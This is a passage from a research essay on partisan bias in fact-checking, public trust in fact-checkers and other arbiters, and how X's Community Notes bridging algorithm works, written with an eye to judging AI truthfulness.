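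In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected to several of fact-checkers' habits, such as treating a statement that contains several facts as one fact and rating predictions about events that have not happened yet. They thought these habits reflected a belief that facts are never open to interpretation, which leads checkers to treat any politician they disagree with as lying. On selection, they mainly objected to publishing a politician's average rating. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, they argued that such averages mislead unless the outlet selects claims neutrally and rates them consistently.

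PolitiFact invited this objection when Adair compared its pages of ratings for each politician to the back of a baseball card and called them a "batting average". A batting average covers every official time at bat, but PolitiFact's ratings cover only the statements it decided to check.

Amazeen replied that Uscinski and Butler had a selection problem of their own in their choice of outlets, and that they gave no numbers for some of their criticisms. Her data on how often checkers agree can't settle the argument about selection, because checkers who agree on every verdict might all prefer to check the same party's falsehoods. Uscinski responded, according to Ballotpedia's summary, that her sample contained so few "true" ratings that the checkers would nearly always agree whatever their reasoning.

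Still, Amazeen could fairly say that biased selection doesn't make a verdict wrong. If a politician misstates the size of the debt, the correction is accurate even if the checker picked the statement out of spite. The critique of selection therefore weakens averages and party tallies much more than it weakens individual fact-checks.

Conservative critics rely heavily on tallies. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, pointed out that PolitiFact had given Donald Trump 57 "pants on fire" ratings and Hillary Clinton seven. In 2025 The Daily Signal counted 68 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of the year. The Washington Examiner made a better argument, that PolitiFact's figures can't show who lies more because they cover only the claims it chose to check. This is right, but it also weakens the complaints based on tallies, since a lopsided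 tally can't prove bias against Republicans any more than it can prove that they lie more.

PolitiFact's defence has problems too. Its audience chief, Ellen Hine, wrote that "without keeping count" it tries to check all sides, but that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. The focus on the party in power fits 2025 but fits 2010 badly, because Democrats then held the presidency and both houses of Congress, yet PolitiFact checked slightly more Republican officeholders. Checking repeat offenders more often is circular, because a politician with many "false" ratings attracts more checks, which then produce more "false" ratings.

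In Policy 360's *Lying in Politics with Bill Adair*, a Duke University podcast, Adair recalls a television viewer asking whether Republicans lie more. He answered that PolitiFact didn't keep score. "And I was lying," he says. PolitiFact did keep count, at least in its early years. It published tallies by politician but not by party, and Adair knew that they showed Republicans telling far more falsehoods. He probably meant to protect PolitiFact's reputation for neutrality, but his denial gives sceptics a good reason to distrust what an outlet says about how it chooses what to check.

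*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024), the most careful study of selection, set ratings aside and counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. It included the many members PolitiFact never checked, whom earlier studies had often left out. After allowing for prominence, social media activity and other factors, it found that being a Republican made a difference of about 0.03 checks a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Being a party leader or recent presidential candidate added about two. A fifth of the members received 90 percent of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than the entire delegations of 22 states combined.

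This is good evidence that PolitiFact didn't single out Republican members of Congress for attention. It is weaker evidence about how PolitiFact chose among their statements. A checker could take 100 statements from each party and still choose mostly false ones from one side, and Ostermeier found his gap in a sample with nearly equal numbers of statements from each party. The study also leaves out presidents, and PolitiFact has published more than 1,000 checks of Trump.

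### When someone else does the judging

If journalists' bias caused the whole gap between the parties, the gap should disappear when other people do the judging. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues tested something close to this on Twitter in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024). They sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to a summary for the University of Oxford, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024).

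The researchers then compared the news the two groups had shared in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate how trustworthy 60 news sites were. Because critics could dismiss those ratings as liberal, the researchers also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. On both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared far more links to sites that Republican raters considered low-quality, as the libertarian magazine Reason reported. So a platform with a neutral rule against sharing low-quality sites would still have penalised more Trump supporters than Biden supporters.

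Mosleh and colleagues argue that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, but they don't claim that Twitter was unbiased. They also warn that users who post election hashtags don't represent conservatives or liberals in general, though they found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which together covered 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

A stronger objection to site ratings is that a poor site can publish a true story, and people can use a true story from a good site to mislead. Goel, Green and colleagues argue in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* that misleading use of true stories may be the far more common kind of misinformation, and ratings of whole sites miss it. *High level of agreement across different news domain quality ratings* (2022) compared six sets of site ratings and found that they mostly correlate highly. That weakens the charge that the result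 depends on who did the rating, but it doesn't show that a site's rating measures the truth of a particular post. Another objection is that the balanced raters judged a list the researchers had given them, made up of the 20 busiest sites in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Any slant in how sites were sorted into those categories would remain after the balanced rating.

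Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, addressed part of this problem by studying posts that ordinary users had picked. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The researchers took 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mainly from the accounts they were connected to. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts that attracted a proposed note and 70 percent of the posts whose notes were rated helpful (13,658 posts, against 5,911 by Democrats). The Republican share of posts with helpful notes was highest on health, at 82 percent, and lowest on the economy, at 64 percent.

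A writer at Science 2.0 objected that the study might show only that Democrats complain more. The researchers had anticipated this. If Democratic volunteers were targeting Republicans unfairly, requiring cross-party agreement should have reduced the imbalance, but it grew from 60 to 70 percent. The writer's objection about timing was stronger, since 18 months is short and the parties' positions on issues such as vaccines have shifted. Organised campaigns can also distort the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Tow Center investigation that found at least 20 cases in which two channels urged their subscribers to rate notes on their posts as unhelpful.

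The researchers also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", Democrats had written more than Republicans. But those posts could be on any topic and many probably had few readers, while volunteers tend to notice political posts that spread widely. The size of the gap also depends on how one infers a poster's party, and two alternative methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

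The notes have a selection problem too, because volunteers choose which posts to write about and miss most of the false ones. Wack and Warren found that, among posts that users had asked Grok to verify and Grok had judged false, only 7 percent carried a displayed note. A difference in what volunteers notice could therefore account for part of the 2.3. But journalists neither picked nor judged these posts, and the gap remained. This makes it hard to blame fact-checkers for all of the gap in their own tallies, though it doesn't show how truthful each party's politicians are.

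### The missing "true" verdicts

Fact-checkers prefer to check doubtful claims, so their published record contains very few accurate ones. In their October 2026 study of verification requests, Wack and Warren counted the verdicts of the 39 organisations in the FACTors dataset. Only 8 percent were "true", or 11 percent with "mostly true" included. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1 percent. The overall share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. New organisations explain only part of the fall, since the share also dropped to 7 percent among those already active by 2018.

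The share of claims rated true is much higher when users choose what to check. Wack and Warren collected X posts from January and February 2026 under which users had asked Grok whether the content was true. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear answer, it judged 51.4 percent true. Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample of its verdicts, a second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84 percent of the "true" ones and 80 percent of the "false" ones. At Wisconsin Watch, a professional outlet that answers readers' questions with a yes or no, 73.7 percent of the checks in the dataset are "true".

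A shortage of "true" verdicts doesn't favour either party by itself. But when an outlet publishes almost only "false" verdicts, its tally by party mostly reflects whose falsehoods it covered. Politicians also have less reason to accept a referee who never rules in their favour. Publishing more confirmations, especially of claims that readers doubt, would give both parties some favourable verdicts and show readers which of their suspicions were mistaken.

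### Measuring neutrality by tone

Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, tried to measure bias from the text of fact-checks. They collected more than 30,000 articles published between 2018 and 2023 by three American outlets (PolitiFact, Snopes and Check Your Fact) and three Indian ones (Alt News, Boom and OpIndia). They used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to list the politicians and parties in each article and label each one positive, negative or neutral, according to whether the article improved or damaged their image. A politician's score is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones, divided by all labels. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat 0 as neutral.

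The average was −0.17 for the American outlets and −0.24 for the Indian ones. Trump scored −0.48 at PolitiFact and Check Your Fact, and −0.61 at Snopes.

The method's main weakness is its definition of neutrality, which requires fact-checkers to praise and criticise politicians equally. An article that corrects a politician's false statement will usually make that politician look bad, however fair it is. If one politician makes more false statements than another, even an even-handed checker will give that politician a lower score. The negative averages may therefore show only that fact-checkers publish corrections, and Trump's scores have the same two possible explanations as the party tallies. Two human annotators checked a sample of the model's output and found about 90 percent of its labels correct, which supports the labels but doesn't address the problem with the definition.

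Comparing outlets within a country is more informative because they cover largely the same politicians. OpIndia gave the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi a score of −0.66, while Alt News gave him −0.28 and Boom −0.07. Gandhi's truthfulness can't explain those differences, so they must come from what the outlets chose to cover or how they wrote about it. The study also found that outlets in the same country named nearly the same leading politicians within any 15-day window but often debunked different stories.

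### Choosing before the answers exist

Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers also check a random sample of representatives, spread across states and levels of seniority, and publish which statements they considered and how they decided what was checkable. Both changes would make selection easier to defend. But a checker still couldn't draw a random sample of everything a politician says, because nobody has a complete list of those statements.

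An evaluator of AI doesn't need such a list, because it asks the questions itself. If it publishes its rule for drawing questions before it sees any answers, draws them at random and counts every answer, true or false, its selectivity in the formula is 1. The share of false answers then estimates the system's real error rate on that pool of questions. Critics can still object to the pool, for instance because it has too many questions about one party's favourite myths, but they can read the rule and object before anyone knows which system or party will look bad in the results.

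## Who trusts fact-checkers, and which judges would both parties accept?

People may reject an arbiter's verdicts even if it chooses its questions fairly. In the United States, Republicans distrust fact-checkers far more than Democrats do. An arbiter's *trust gap* is the difference between parties in the share of people who trust it. An arbiter of AI would probably have the same trust gap as fact-checkers if the public saw it as another fact-checker.

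### The size of the gap

The usual figures come from early 2019, when Pew Research Center asked Americans whether fact-checking by news outlets and other organisations deals fairly with all sides or tends to favour one. Seventy percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats said it favours one side (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*). The public as a whole split almost evenly. Independents who leaned toward a party answered much like its members, with 65 percent of those leaning Democratic considering fact-checkers fair, compared with 37 percent of those leaning Republican.

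Pew doesn't seem to have asked the question again, so the gap's current size is unknown. The closest current measure is trust in national news organisations, which Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) tracks over ten years. The table shows the percentage of each party, including independents who lean toward it, with at least some trust in information from these organisations.

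| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 83 | 70 | 13 |
| March 2017 | 84 | 56 | 28 |
| July 2019 | 86 | 64 | 22 |
| November 2019 | 81 | 49 | 32 |
| June 2021 | 78 | 35 | 43 |
| September 2024 | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| March 2025 | 81 | 53 | 28 |
| September 2025 | 69 | 44 | 25 |
| September 2026 | 73 | 50 | 23 |

The partisan gap in trust in national news has nearly halved since 2021, to 23 points in 2026, mostly because Republicans regained some trust. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, reports a similar recent change in Gallup's polling, where a sharp increase among Republicans lifted trust in the media slightly above the previous year's record low. But we can't tell from this whether the gap for fact-checkers has narrowed since 2019. The gap for national news was 22 points in July 2019 and 32 that November, so the 2026 figure could mean no change or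 a large improvement. Pew also changed the wording of its question over the decade.

### Trust in government sources follows power

If a government agency were the judge, the partisan gap in trust would probably reverse when the presidency changed parties, so an agency may be no more acceptable to both parties than a newsroom, even if it looks more official. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans how much they trust information from federal agencies. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, under Donald Trump, the share with at least a moderate amount of trust rose from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats.

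AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which gives the full results, includes the same question from September 2020, near the end of Trump's first term. Republican trust went from 48 percent then to 26 percent under Biden and 49 percent after Trump returned. Democratic trust moved the opposite way, as one would expect, from 56 to 72 to 41 percent, but it is now well below its 2020 level.

The trust Republicans have regained is also weak. Only 9 percent trust federal agencies "a great deal" or "quite a bit", compared with 8 percent in 2024. Nearly all of the Republican increase came from the middle answer, "a moderate amount". Among Democrats, strong trust fell from 30 percent to 12 percent. The poll interviewed 1,036 adults, so each party's figures could be off by several points, but sampling error can't account for changes this large.

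Winning power doesn't always restore a party's trust. In the same poll, the share of Democrats with high trust in government certifications of election results fell from 65 percent in 2024 to 44 percent, according to an Associated Press report in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). The Republican share was 29 percent, only slightly higher than before, even though officials had since certified their candidate's victory. A federal arbiter of AI could therefore lose one party's trust at each election without gaining the other's.

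### Why Republicans trust fact-checkers less

Part of the answer is that Republicans distrust the press in general. In the 2019 survey, 89 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats said that news organisations favour one side. That gap is 32 points, smaller than the 41 for fact-checkers, which might suggest that fact-checkers have an additional problem of their own. But percentage points mislead when one figure is close to 100. We can compare odds instead, dividing the share who gave an answer by the share who didn't:

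- For news organisations, the odds were 89/11 = 8.1 among Republicans and 57/43 = 1.3 among Democrats, a ratio of about 6.1.
- For fact-checkers, they were 70/30 = 2.3 among Republicans and 29/71 = 0.41 among Democrats, a ratio of about 5.7.

By this measure, the parties disagree about fact-checkers roughly as much as they disagree about the press. Both parties think fact-checkers are fairer than news organisations. General distrust can therefore explain the size of the gap, but it doesn't explain why Republicans distrust the press so much more than Democrats do.

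Party leaders may have taught Republicans to distrust fact-checkers. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, told the Associated Press that fact-checkers were already under attack by 2012, mainly from Republicans, and that Trump "sped up a trend that had already begun" (*No more fact-checking for Meta*, MarketBeat, 2025). The timing of Pew's figures fits this explanation. Republican trust in national news fell by 14 points between February 2016 and March 2017, while Trump was campaigning against the press and taking office, and Democratic trust barely moved.

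*Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), a summary of research by Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT, reports that Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, reasoned more carefully on a test, or had better web skills trusted fact-checkers even less than other Republicans did. These traits made no such difference among Democrats. We would expect this if politically engaged Republicans, who would probably hear the most from party leaders, were repeating those leaders' criticism. However, well-informed Republicans may also know more about what fact-checkers have published and have drawn their own conclusions. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to show some Republicans a leader's attack and others the fact-checkers' record.

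*PARTISAN TILT*, from the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, counted 62 PolitiFact ratings of Trump and other Republicans over five months of 2025 and found that 52 were "mostly false" or worse. Such tallies can't prove bias, but a reader who repeatedly sees one party's politicians rated false may conclude that the fact-checkers are biased.

An experiment in Argentina suggests that even correct verdicts can make a fact-checker look partisan. During the 2021 midterm campaign, when COVID-19 divided the parties, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (*The fact-checking dilemma*, 2025) showed 5,757 people real tweets reporting numbers of COVID-19 cases, each followed by a fact-check that correctly confirmed or refuted it. Seeing the fact-checks improved people's opinion of the fact-checker but also made them see it as ideologically biased. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Doubt the Messenger*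 (2022), found that people were more willing to share fact-checks that suited their side.

Lopsided verdicts can't fully explain Republicans' distrust, though. Martel and Rand found that Republicans were less likely to trust fact-checkers whether the organisation leaned left or right. If Republicans were objecting only to rulings against their side, they should have made an exception for conservative fact-checkers. Perhaps many participants didn't know which way an organisation leaned, or perhaps the word "fact-checker" now sounds liberal to them.

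Fact-checkers have also made mistakes. Steve Hayes, who edits the centre-right site The Dispatch, told the Associated Press that these mistakes justified some conservative suspicion, but that some Republicans simply disliked being caught saying false things. Mistakes would produce a gap in trust between the parties only if they mostly hurt Republicans, or if Republicans heard more about them. Hayes gave no count of errors by party, and this explanation is hard to test without one.

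These explanations probably reinforce each other. A leader's accusation of bias is easier to believe when the published verdicts look one-sided, and a single real mistake then seems to confirm it. An arbiter of AI can control its errors and its choice of questions, but not what party leaders say about it.

The American pattern may not apply elsewhere. Lyons, Merola and colleagues (2020) surveyed 6,067 people in six European countries and found that people in Sweden and Germany knew more about fact-checking and accepted it more than people in the other four. This suggests that a country's institutions and press matter as well as party politics, though a survey taken at one time can't show which features are responsible.

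### Labels can work without trust

Distrust of fact-checkers would matter less if people believed their corrections anyway. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments on a total of 14,133 Americans. All participants saw a mix of true and false headlines, but only some saw warning labels, similar to Facebook's, on most of the false ones. In ten experiments, participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them.

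| | Reduction in belief in false headlines | Reduction in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| **Those who most distrusted fact-checkers** | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Among the most distrustful people, the labels were about half as effective at reducing belief and two-thirds as effective at reducing sharing. The researchers saw no sign that the labels made anyone believe a falsehood more strongly.

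MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists five possible reasons why people who say they distrust fact-checkers still respond to them:

- They can accept that one particular headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general.
- They may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it.
- Some Republicans may express distrust in surveys to signal loyalty to their party, without fully meaning it.
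- They may trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check.
- The label may prompt them to look at the headline more carefully and notice other signs that it is false.

If people distrust only how fact-checkers choose claims, an evaluator that chooses its questions by a public rule could win many of them over. If labels work by prompting readers to look more closely, they will help less with claims readers can't judge for themselves, including many technical answers from AI systems.

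The experiments also guaranteed that participants saw the labels. Outside an experiment, people can avoid a fact-checker they dislike, so distrust can stop fact-checks from reaching people who would have responded to them. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, told the Associated Press that fact-checking tends to reach people who are already knowledgeable and wary. Labels on a social network overcome this problem by appearing next to the false post, but only while the company allows them.

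Who issues the label may also matter, though *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. In a 2020 experiment that the paper reviews, Yaqub and colleagues found that labels from fact-checkers discouraged people from sharing false stories more than labels from news media, the public or an AI system did.

### What people say they want in a judge

Few news outlets are acceptable to both parties. Pew asked about 30 news sources in a 2025 survey, and Forbes and The Wall Street Journal were the only two that more people trusted than distrusted among supporters of each party (Bauder, *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources they trust*). Both specialise in business news. Local news does better as a category. In Pew's September 2026 survey, 69 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in it.

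AP-NORC asked about judges more directly. It asked people how likely they would be to consider information factual if it had certain characteristics. The table shows the percentage of adults who answered "extremely" or "very" likely.

| Characteristic | Percent |
|---|---|
| Based in data | 60 |
| Verified by scientists | 49 |
| Verified by an academic institution | 39 |
| From a nonpartisan source | 39 |
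| Verified by federal government agencies | 19 |
| Verified by the media | 17 |
| From someone they agree with politically | 12 |
| Verified by an AI bot or agent | 9 |

People trust scientists far more than government or the media, and they trust AI least. In the same poll, 71 percent said it was very or extremely important that factual information explain how it was gathered, while only 21 percent said it was that important for it to contain information they agree with. The experiment in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* also found that people trusted crowd-written notes that gave reasons somewhat more than expert flags that gave none.

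People may understate how much agreement matters to them, since few would admit to calling information factual because it suits them. Party differences in support for fact-checkers' labels are smaller than the 2019 trust gap suggests. Rand and Martel polled nearly 1,000 Americans in January 2025 and reported the results in *We need content moderation*, an opinion article in The Hill. In their poll, 83 percent of respondents and 63 percent of Republicans supported putting "false information" labels, with links to correct information, on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. In an earlier Boston University poll, *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info*, 63 percent of adults found it acceptable for independent fact-checkers to verify posts about public health.

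If the 2019 figure still holds, 70 percent of Republicans think fact-checkers favour one side and 63 percent support their labels, so at least a third must do both. These people might think a biased fact-checker is better than none. The question's wording may also have raised support, since it described the fact-checkers as independent and the linked information as verifiably correct, which critics dispute.

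### Nine kinds of jury

The most detailed evidence about acceptable judges comes from Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 3,000 Americans, chosen to match the national population, about who should decide whether posts on a platform such as Facebook are "harmfully misleading". Participants rated hypothetical "juries" of nine kinds:

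- **Experts:** three specialists in the subject (such as health professionals for medical claims), three professional fact-checkers, or three journalists.
- **Laypeople:** a random sample of the country, a random sample of the platform's users, or a politically balanced group.
- **Judges that are not juries:** a computer algorithm, the head of the company, or a coin flip.

The researchers randomly varied the lay juries' size (3, 30 or 3,000 people) and whether members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning. For both lay and expert juries, they varied whether members discussed the content or judged it separately. Each participant saw 20 juries in pairs, rating both juries in each pair and then choosing one.

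The ratings combined answers to five seven-point questions about satisfaction with the outcome, trustworthiness, fairness, whether the platform should keep using the jury, and whether the jury should have the authority to decide. The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with the jury's decision, which makes the ratings a demanding test of perceived legitimacy.

The table gives the average ratings for the simplest version of each jury, which had three members, no discussion and, for laypeople, no knowledge test. The averages include ratings from people of every party.

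| Judge | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 4.17 |
| Fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative laypeople | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Fact-checkers did almost as well as specialists and clearly better than journalists. The head of the company did no better than a coin flip, which is a bad sign for AI developers who want the public to accept their own reports on their models' truthfulness.

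**Size.** Lay juries of 30 had higher ratings than juries of three, but increasing the number to 3,000 brought no further benefit.

**Knowledge.** Requiring jurors to pass a test also raised the ratings of all three kinds of lay jury.

Allowing discussion raised participants' rating of the specialists by 0.16 points and their ratings of most other juries by about as much. The increase was smaller for journalists and close to zero for a three-person politically balanced jury. Participants may have expected such a jury to argue along party lines, though the survey didn't measure this.

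A small, politically balanced jury did 0.17 points better than a small representative one. That advantage disappeared when juries had 30 members who had passed the test and could talk to each other. Representative juries then averaged 4.21 and balanced ones 4.15, too close to say which did better. So balance seems most useful for a small panel, where a random draw could easily favour one party.

Martel and colleagues conclude that the best lay juries are about as legitimate as experts. Their ratings comparison was with specialists who didn't discuss the content. Specialists who did discuss it averaged about 4.33, slightly above either lay jury. But when participants chose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries and the specialists with discussion about equally often, 66 to 68 percent of the time.

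Republicans and Democrats rated lay juries similarly and disagreed mostly about experts. Republicans rated every kind of expert lower than Democrats did, and the gap was larger for fact-checkers than for subject specialists. Even so, when all juries were in their simplest form, Republicans rated specialists and fact-checkers highest. When the lay juries were improved, Republicans rated the best of them above the best expert panels. Democrats preferred the best expert panels, and independents rated the two about the same (4.01 for laypeople and 3.98 for experts).

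A knowledge test generally made lay juries more acceptable to both Republicans and Democrats, but it had no detectable effect on how Republicans rated politically balanced juries. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans don't object to expertise itself but may object to who the experts are. This fits the idea that people can trust fact-checkers' skill while suspecting them of bias.

For an arbiter that needs support from both parties, these results favour subject specialists over journalists, and a lay jury of about 30 informed people over a handful of volunteers. A panel combining specialists with laypeople might satisfy both parties, but the researchers didn't test one. In Rand and Martel's January 2025 poll, about 40 percent of respondents wanted platforms to use fact-checkers and users together, while only 8 percent (11 percent of Republicans) wanted users alone.

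The experiment didn't measure accuracy. Participants liked discussion, but in research on group judgment, discussion sometimes improves decisions and sometimes worsens them. The juries were hypothetical, and the survey concerned private companies' decisions about social media posts. Americans might rate the same juries differently if a government appointed them or if they judged a chatbot's answers.

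### Impartial but less legitimate

Imagining that you disagree with a decision is easier than facing one you dislike. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users specific decisions about real posts. They started with 58 posts involving hate speech, incitement or misinformation, and kept nine that divided opinion. Each participant saw four posts, each with a random decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users.

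On a legitimacy scale from 5 to 25, expert panels scored 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above user juries. The researchers had expected juries to seem the most legitimate, because juries are independent and democratic.

When participants compared the four at the end, 51 percent named the algorithm the most impartial, compared with 28 percent for experts. But 41 percent named experts the most trustworthy, compared with 30 percent for the algorithm. People were also divided over the algorithm, which 34 percent named the least trustworthy, while only 9 percent said this of experts. A judge that must satisfy opposing parties may benefit more from having few strong opponents than from having the most enthusiastic supporters.

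The participants' comments help explain why impartiality wasn't enough. Forty-two percent said a group could be more trustworthy or impartial than one moderator. Some would accept an algorithm's decisions only under conditions such as human oversight, so an arbiter that uses software to judge AI answers may need to show that people supervise the software, even if it is fair.

Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each step up in the researchers' measure of agreement added 1.9 points to the legitimacy score, slightly more than the whole difference between experts and algorithms. Some of this effect comes from how the score is constructed, because one of its five questions asks whether the participant was satisfied with how the decision-maker handled the case. But the results were consistent when the researchers analysed the five questions separately, so agreement seems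 to affect trust and perceived fairness too.

The study used paid online workers and posts selected for being divisive, so it probably exaggerates the role of disagreement in everyday decisions. It was also too small to compare the parties reliably. Still, it suggests that a good procedure can soften the reaction to an unwelcome verdict but usually can't eliminate it.

### Corrections from one's own side

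A correction may be more convincing when it comes from someone expected to stay silent. Adam Berinsky tested this in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), using rumours about the 2010 US health care law, such as the false claim that it would create "death panels" to decide who received care. Many Republicans had repeated that claim. When a Republican politician refuted it, people became more willing to reject it, whatever their party. Berinsky also found that corrections carry a risk, because repeating a rumour can make it more familiar and therefore easier to believe.

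Benegal and Scruggs similarly found in *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (2018) that corrections from Republicans were the most likely to persuade people that scientists agree about climate change, though the size of the effect depended on the listener's party.

An unexpected source can be so persuasive because the listener thinks it would rarely make a claim unless the claim were true. Suppose a listener thinks a rumour damaging to Democrats has a 50 percent chance of being false. The listener expects a Democratic senator to deny it with probability 0.9 if it is false and 0.8 if it is true. A denial from this senator raises the listener's belief that the rumour is false only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. If the listener expects a Republican senator to deny it with probability 0.3 if it is false and 0.05 if it is true, the Republican's denial raises that belief to 0.3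 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 86 percent.

A conservative who expects PolitiFact to call almost any Republican claim false learns little when it does, however careful the article is. That reader should learn more when PolitiFact confirms a Republican's claim or when a conservative outlet rejects one. Adair told the Associated Press that fact-checking will probably need influential Republicans to defend the importance of truth, and he praised The Dispatch for aggressive fact-checking from the right.

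Openly partisan fact-checkers may therefore be useful. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found in an online experiment that warnings from such fact-checkers can correct people's false beliefs. An arbiter of AI could have known conservatives and known liberals review the same answers and sign the verdicts they accept. Readers would then see when reviewers had ruled against their own side's interest.

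This would work only if partisans kept seeing those reviewers as their own. A Republican who regularly rejects Republican claims may soon look like a Democrat to other Republicans, and the signature would lose its value. The experiments tested single corrections, so we can't infer from them how many unwelcome verdicts a reviewer could issue before losing credibility.

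## Can cross-party crowd ratings replace an expert judge?

Politicians who reject a rumour that helps their own party are persuasive but rare. X's Community Notes programme seeks a similar signal from ordinary users by requiring support from raters who usually disagree with each other, a rule researchers call *bridging*. If bridging reliably identified true statements, a judge of AI truthfulness could work without experts whom one party distrusts.

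### From ratings to a published note

Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and its staff explained the method in October 2022 in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). X publishes the code and the rating data, so outsiders can check how it works. The main steps are:

1. A contributor writes a short note on a post, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.
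3. X's software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, using this formula:

   predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

4. X shows the note if its note term is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also meet some further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings.

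The rater term measures how generously a person rates notes in general. Two people who often rate the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoint scores with opposite signs, and X doesn't ask raters which party they support. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the formula accounts for everything else.

The formula and the 0.40 threshold date from the 2022 paper, and *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) confirms that X's main model still uses them. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

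A simplified example shows what the formula does. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (so their rater terms are 0), and they belong to two camps with viewpoint scores of +1 and −1. One camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0:

1 = 0.2 + note term + note's viewpoint

0 = 0.2 + note term − note's viewpoint

Adding the two equations gives a note term of 0.3, which is below the threshold. The table compares this note with two others.

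| Note | Average rating, +1 camp | Average rating, −1 camp | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Hidden |
| **B** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | Shown |
| **C** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.375 | Shown |

Note A stays hidden even if one camp greatly outnumbers the other. If 90 of the note's 100 raters belong to the +1 camp, 90 percent of the ratings are "helpful", which would have satisfied Twitter's original 84 percent rule. But the two equations don't change, so the note term is still 0.3, and a party can't get a note published just by sending more raters.

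Note C shows that bridging doesn't require a majority in both camps. Its note term clears the threshold even though most of the −1 camp disliked it. X's other conditions may block some notes like this.

Unlike the example, the real calculation penalises large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the mean and of each rater and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint score. Because viewpoint scores are penalised less, the software attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs support from raters with varied viewpoints to get a high note term. Wojcik and colleagues chose these values because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

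The penalty on the note term also makes notes with few ratings harder to publish. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. Note B would therefore need 12 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note whose ratings would otherwise give it a term of 0.5 would need 36.

The method has a single viewpoint scale. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) defend this in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* by pointing out that one dimension explains over 83 percent of the variation in US congressional votes. That argument is weaker for countries where parties divide along several lines.

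### Trust in the notes

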